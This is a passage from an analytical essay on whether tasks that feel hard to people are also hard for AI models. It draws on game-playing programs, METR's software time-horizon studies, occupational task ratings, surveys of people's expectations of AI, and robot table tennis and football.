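The program would also have to play a neglected game without physics, such as Baba Is You. In that game, the player pushes words around a grid to change the rules, for example so that walls no longer block the way. It requires planning and unusual ideas, but a computer can simulate every move exactly. If the same team and budget produced a champion at Baba Is You but not at Angry Birds, physics would be the likely reason. The team could then try The Incredible Machine, in which players build contraptions out of parts such as balls and ropes, to see whether the problem extends to other physics puzzles.

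Someone could run a much cheaper test now by giving a leading 2026 model the 34 *DeepPHY* levels and some new ones. The model should be allowed to keep notes, replay levels and write its own simulator, since the 2017 teams could do all of this. For a fair comparison, good human players would need to get the same levels and the same number of attempts. If the model beat them, that would largely settle the question. If it lost, we still wouldn't know how well a program built for the game could play.

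## Does felt difficulty predict machine difficulty when both are measured?

Games provide few results, and people remember many of them because they were surprising. Ordinary work offers far more tasks to compare. For some of these tasks, researchers have timed people or asked workers how long the work takes, and have had AI models try the same tasks. The best support so far for the plain view comes from software tasks, which models complete less often the longer they take a skilled person.

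### Timing programmers

METR, a research nonprofit, runs the best-known of these comparisons. The original version, described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), used 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take a person a few seconds. One of the harder tasks, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes about eight hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, and 16 models released between 2019 and 2025 tried each task about eight times.

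The time people needed accounted for about 83% of the variation in the models' average success rate. That is a very strong relation for a single number that doesn't describe what the task involves.

METR describes each model by its time horizon, the length of task, in human time, that the model completes half the time. The formula behind it is:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(-β × log₂(h / t)))

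Here h is the model's horizon, t is the time the task takes a person, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's tasks β averages about 0.6. A model with a two-hour horizon should therefore complete 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every 207 days since 2019. If the formula holds, models master tasks roughly in order of how long the tasks take people. At that rate of doubling, models should master a task about 20 months, or three doublings, after one that takes people an eighth as long. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that models were still getting better quickly at the skills used in AI research, but that their abilities were becoming harder to measure.

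The human times are not exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis, allowing for failed attempts and for tasks that few people had tried. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between testers would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

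### What human time leaves out

The time a task takes is only one of the four measures of felt difficulty, and it can rank tasks differently from the others. Eight hours of routine programming may feel less demanding than one hour of a hard proof.

The answer also depends on whom METR times. On a small set of real fixes to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, but worse than the maintainers' times did. An expert who judged difficulty by their own speed would therefore have overestimated how well the models would do.

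Tasks that take people the same amount of time can also differ greatly in difficulty for a machine. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. How long a task took people was almost no help in predicting which third it would fall into.

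Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked for such gaps in METR's larger set of 228 tasks. They used the results of 26 models to estimate how hard each task was for AI, then plotted that difficulty against the time people needed. The two rose together over most of the range, from seconds to many hours, but difficulty for AI barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes. It therefore rose much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases in human time.

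A forecaster who used the time people need for two software tasks to predict which is harder for AI would usually be right if one took a minute and the other a day, but would do little better than guessing if they took five minutes and twenty minutes.

### Text tasks from ordinary jobs

The relation is much weaker outside software. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, used more than 6,000 tasks from the same US government database that Schaal used to forecast automation. They wrote realistic examples of each task and had 41 language models do them. Workers experienced in each job then gave the answers more than 60,000 ratings. An answer counted as a success if the worker thought a manager would accept it without edits.

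The models succeeded 60% of the time. Their success rate was only about 6.6 percentage points lower on tasks that took people ten times as long. Under METR's formula, with β at 0.6, a tenfold increase in task time would lower a 50% chance of success to 12%.

The results also varied by type of work. Models did significantly worse on longer tasks in about half of the job families, while task length had no clear relation to success in the rest.

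Some of the difference probably comes from the studies' methods. The workers reported how long a task would take, and errors in those reports make any real relation look weaker. Mertens and colleagues used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model could save time, which removed many of the tasks that models can't do at all. A worker reading an answer may also miss mistakes that METR's automatic tests would catch.

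Even so, the study is a reason not to assume that the software result applies everywhere. If task length hardly affects success, newer models improve on short and long tasks together, and there is no clear order in which models master tasks. Mertens and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared models from 2025 with older ones, with the success rate rising by about the same amount at every length.

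However, the study does not support the inverse version of Moravec's paradox. Models did not do significantly better in any job family on the tasks that took people longer.

### Different domains, different horizons

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies the same measure to nine existing tests, including school mathematics contests, science questions and the everyday use of a computer. These were the results in mid-2025:

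| Domain | Time horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and mathematics contests | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen | 40 to 100 times shorter | About the same |
| Tesla's self-driving system | Not comparable | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | No meaningful figure | No meaningful figure |

The computer tasks are ordinary chores, such as changing a setting or editing a document. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* notes that people completed about 73% of the tasks in OSWorld, one of these tests, and typically needed less than two minutes for each. The best models at the time completed a little over 40%. A forecaster who ranked tasks by human time would have expected models to master these chores well before hour-long programming tasks, but models reached a one-hour horizon in programming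 first.

OSWorld reports that 75% of the failures it examined came from inaccurate mouse clicks. Moravec would probably have recognised this cause, because pointing at a button requires seeing and moving, even when the hand is simulated. But it can't be the whole explanation, because models did just as badly on WebArena, a test in which they could read the structure of the web page as text.

Questions about videos also depart from the pattern, since accuracy falls only moderately as the videos get longer. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. A longer video takes a person longer to watch, but questions about it don't necessarily require more steps of reasoning. Longer programming tasks usually do require more steps, and a mistake at any of them can spoil the result, which may be why length predicts success so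 well in software.

Even within software, another measure of human difficulty failed to predict whether a model would succeed. Clients presumably pay more for work they consider harder, but METR found that the prices paid for a set of freelance programming jobs did not predict whether OpenAI's model o1 could do them.

METR's newest tasks suggest that domains also differ in whether answers can be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This difference is close to Narayanan's distinction between closed and open domains, since a computer can mark a programming problem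 but not a research idea.

METR warns that all these tests are probably easier for AI than real work of the same kind. Test makers prefer tasks that are cheap to run and score, and models improve fastest on those tasks. The tests hardly cover the key skills of nursing and management, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the US.

### How both patterns can be true

The time a task takes humans can predict machine difficulty very well within each domain but not at all between domains. The scores below are invented and run from 1 (very easy) to 10 (very hard).

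| Task | Difficulty for people | Difficulty for machines |
|---|---|---|
| Programming, short | 3 | 2 |
| Programming, medium | 6 | 3 |
| Programming, long | 9 | 4 |
| Computer chore, short | 1 | 6 |
| Computer chore, medium | 4 | 7 |
| Computer chore, long | 7 | 8 |

Among the programming tasks, the ones that are harder for people are also harder for machines, with a correlation of 1. The same is true of the chores. But across all six tasks the correlation is exactly 0, because every chore is harder for machines than every programming task, while the chores are slightly easier for people on average.

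A forecaster who ranked these tasks by how hard they are for people would correctly order all six pairs of tasks from the same domain. They would correctly order only three of the nine pairs that compare a programming task with a chore, which is worse than guessing would do on average.

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in real data when they gave puzzles to people and AI models. The correlation was positive within each kind of puzzle but negative when all the puzzles were pooled. Forecasts about games mix domains even more. Checkers and chess resemble each other as closely as two programming tasks do, but Go and Angry Birds have little in common beyond being games.

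### What people expect a model to get right

All the comparisons so far use time, price or workers' reports. Researchers have also studied people's expectations of AI directly, asking whether models fail at the questions people consider hard.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, tested 32 language models from 2020 to 2023 on five kinds of question: addition, anagrams, facts about cities, science and rearranging information. They asked each question in 15 wordings. They measured difficulty by simple features that matched people's expectations in a separate study, such as the number of digits carried in a sum or letters in an anagram. They converted these features into a difficulty score, the percentage of people expected to fail. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores about 35, while adding two numbers of more than 20 digits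 can score almost 99.

The models made more mistakes as the questions got harder for people, and the correlations were high in nearly every case. On average, people's sense of difficulty predicted the models' mistakes well within each kind of question.

Felt difficulty was a poor guide to which questions the models would reliably get right. Models that could add 50-digit numbers sometimes failed at 3,913 plus 92. No model in Meta's LLaMA family got 60% of even the easiest questions right in any of the five areas. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. The one clear exception was GPT-4's almost perfect performance on easy science questions.

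People who can solve hard sums rarely fail at easy ones, so someone who has seen a model add 50-digit numbers may stop checking its small sums. Zhou and colleagues also found that newer models were more likely than older ones to give a plausible wrong answer instead of avoiding the question, and that people often overlooked such errors.

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues later collected examples of similar mistakes by OpenAI's o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other 2024 models. They picked the examples by hand, so the collection shows that the problem persisted but not how common it was. Models have improved greatly since then, and some of these mistakes may now be rare.

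### Generalising from one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people form these expectations. Respondents recruited online went through three steps:

1. They read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly.
2. They saw how a model had answered a different question.
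3. They could then change their estimate for the first question.

The survey collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tests, on subjects from law to logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. When they did, the changes followed a pattern, so that a wrong answer about chemistry, for example, made people doubt that the model could answer a question about metabolism. Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict when people would change their minds, and it could tell such cases from the others fairly well. It also predicted that wrong answers would change people's minds more often than right ones.

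They then used these predicted beliefs to compare eight language models. A model scored well if people would be confident about the questions it got right and doubtful about those it got wrong. The score also depended on how serious mistakes were. For a user who needed at least 50% confidence to rely on a model, correct and incorrect answers counted equally. For a user who needed 99%, each incorrect answer counted 99 times as much as a correct one.

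| Model | Score when 50% confidence is enough | Score when the user needs 99% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 (best of eight) | 0.379 (worst of eight) |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| Alpaca, a small model | 0.466 (worst of eight) | 0.392 (best of eight) |

GPT-4 answered the most questions correctly, but its successes made people too confident about its other answers. The differences in the last column are small, though, and they are based on beliefs predicted by a model of people, not reported by people. The result is better evidence that people can be overconfident about a strong model than that a weak model is safer to use.

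One of the models, Llama-2, correctly tracked the players on a football team as they swapped positions, then got an almost identical question wrong. The respondents had reasonably expected it to get both right.

The economists Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux found a related error with standardised mathematics questions. The AI's results were unrelated to how hard the questions were for people. Yet people expected AI to do worse on the questions that people find harder, and they took success on a hard question as a sign that AI would manage the easier ones.

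The same reasoning would lead someone who had watched AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol to expect AI to master Angry Birds quickly. The inference is sound for people, because someone who does well at one demanding task usually has abilities that help with easier ones, but AlphaGo had no abilities that would help it play Angry Birds.

This evidence doesn't settle whether experts make the same mistake as lay people. Vafa and colleagues surveyed the general public, and they suggest that expectations may vary between people and change as people learn more about AI. The closest evidence about experts comes from the surveys of machine learning researchers. Their 90% confidence about Angry Birds looks like the lay error, but their forecast dates scored slightly better than the same dates shuffled among the tasks. The researchers also had technical knowledge that the public lacked, so a wrong forecast doesn't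 show that they judged a task by how hard it felt.

### Table tennis and football

Games that need a body test Moravec's claim about perception and movement most directly. In table tennis, a player has to judge the ball's speed and spin and move the bat into place within a fraction of a second. The time humans take doesn't help rank the difficulty of such a task, since returning a serve takes less time than reading a chess position. Nguyen and Fithian therefore doubt that human time is the best measure of difficulty for robotics.

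In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that its table tennis robot had played 29 people, beating all the beginners and 55% of the intermediate players but losing to every advanced player. The robot couldn't serve, so DeepMind adjusted the rules. It played like a strong amateur at best, eight years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and 27 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Robots may have improved a lot since 2024, but champion-level chess and Go came first.

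Football has taken longer still. Researchers started RoboCup, a football tournament for robots, in 1997, the year Deep Blue beat the world's best chess player. Their goal was for a team of humanoid robots to beat the World Cup winners by 2050. Although children play football, the researchers didn't assume it would be easy for machines, and they gave themselves about half a century to reach that goal.

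Both games therefore fit Moravec's prediction, but they also fit the structural view. A robot can't match AlphaZero's millions of practice games, because even if it played ten-minute games of table tennis without a break, it would finish only about 53,000 in a year. It can play more games in a simulation, but these help only if the simulated ball spins and bounces like a real one. Angry Birds programs had the same difficulty with falling blocks. The robot also needs motors and cameras that are fast enough, which a chess program doesn't need.

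A physical game with a nearly perfect simulator, if one existed, would make it easier to choose between the two explanations. If robots mastered the game soon after the simulator became available, that would suggest they had lacked practice. If they still took decades, perception and movement would seem hard in themselves.

### Video games that children finish

A machine can play a video game without a body, but it still has to interpret the screen. Pokémon Blue, a role-playing game from the 1990s, is a useful example because many children finish it and it doesn't require quick reactions. The player explores towns and caves, collects creatures and chooses their moves in turn-based fights. A person typically needs around 25 to 30 hours to finish the game.

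In May 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro became one of the first general language models to finish the game. Its first run took about 813 hours, and a second took about half as long. Software written by an independent developer helped it, partly by reading information such as the player's location from the game's memory, so Gemini, unlike a child, didn't have to get everything from the picture.

By then, models could already do well in mathematics contests that most adults would fail, so a game that children finish came later, as Moravec's paradox might lead us to expect. But Pokémon may have been hard mainly because it is much longer than a mathematics problem, which fits on a page. Gemini had to remember where it had been and what it was trying to do over thousands of moves.

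Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because general models also did badly at the two-minute games that Ying and colleagues tested.

### How fast the gap is closing

AI has been improving quickly at tasks done on a screen. On the computer chores that METR examined, the time horizon was about 50 times shorter than in software but was doubling about as fast. A 50-fold gap is fewer than six doublings, which at four months each is a lag of a little under two years. ARC Prize's video games went from almost unsolved to mostly solved within about six months in 2026.

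Progress has been slower in the physical world, judging by the one case METR could measure. Tesla's self-driving system improved by about 0.6 doublings a year, or roughly 1.5 times, whereas a horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year. Human drivers are also very hard to match, because they go a long time between serious mistakes. In 2026, Leet and colleagues tested robot arms and found that fluent language models still couldn't handle objects efficiently.

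Forecasters should therefore avoid treating all tasks that feel effortless as one group. Clicking a button, walking through a Pokémon cave and returning a serve are all easy for many children, but machines may master them many years apart.

### How far a forecaster who ranks by feel would go wrong

| Tasks to rank | Likely result of ranking by feel |
|---|---|
| Software tasks of very different lengths | Hardly misleading |
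| Software tasks of 2 to 30 minutes | Little better than guessing |
| Text tasks within one kind of job | Slightly helpful in about half of job families, no clear help in the rest |
| Questions of one kind, such as sums | A good guide on average, but overconfident about the easy ones |
| Programming against computer chores | Misleading, at least in 2025 |
| Board games against physical sports | Misleading, in the direction Moravec expected |

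Felt difficulty misleads forecasters most when they compare different domains, but none of these results supports the idea that it always misleads them. A forecaster who assumed that the harder a task is for people, the easier it is for machines would make very bad predictions about METR's software tasks.

In practice, it is hard to tell where one domain ends and another begins. Programming and computer chores both involve sitting at a keyboard, and many people would have grouped them together. METR could separate them only after finding that models' horizons differed by a factor of 40 or more. A forecaster has to draw the line before seeing the results, using a criterion other than feel, such as whether a computer can check the answers or whether the task depends on accurate movement.
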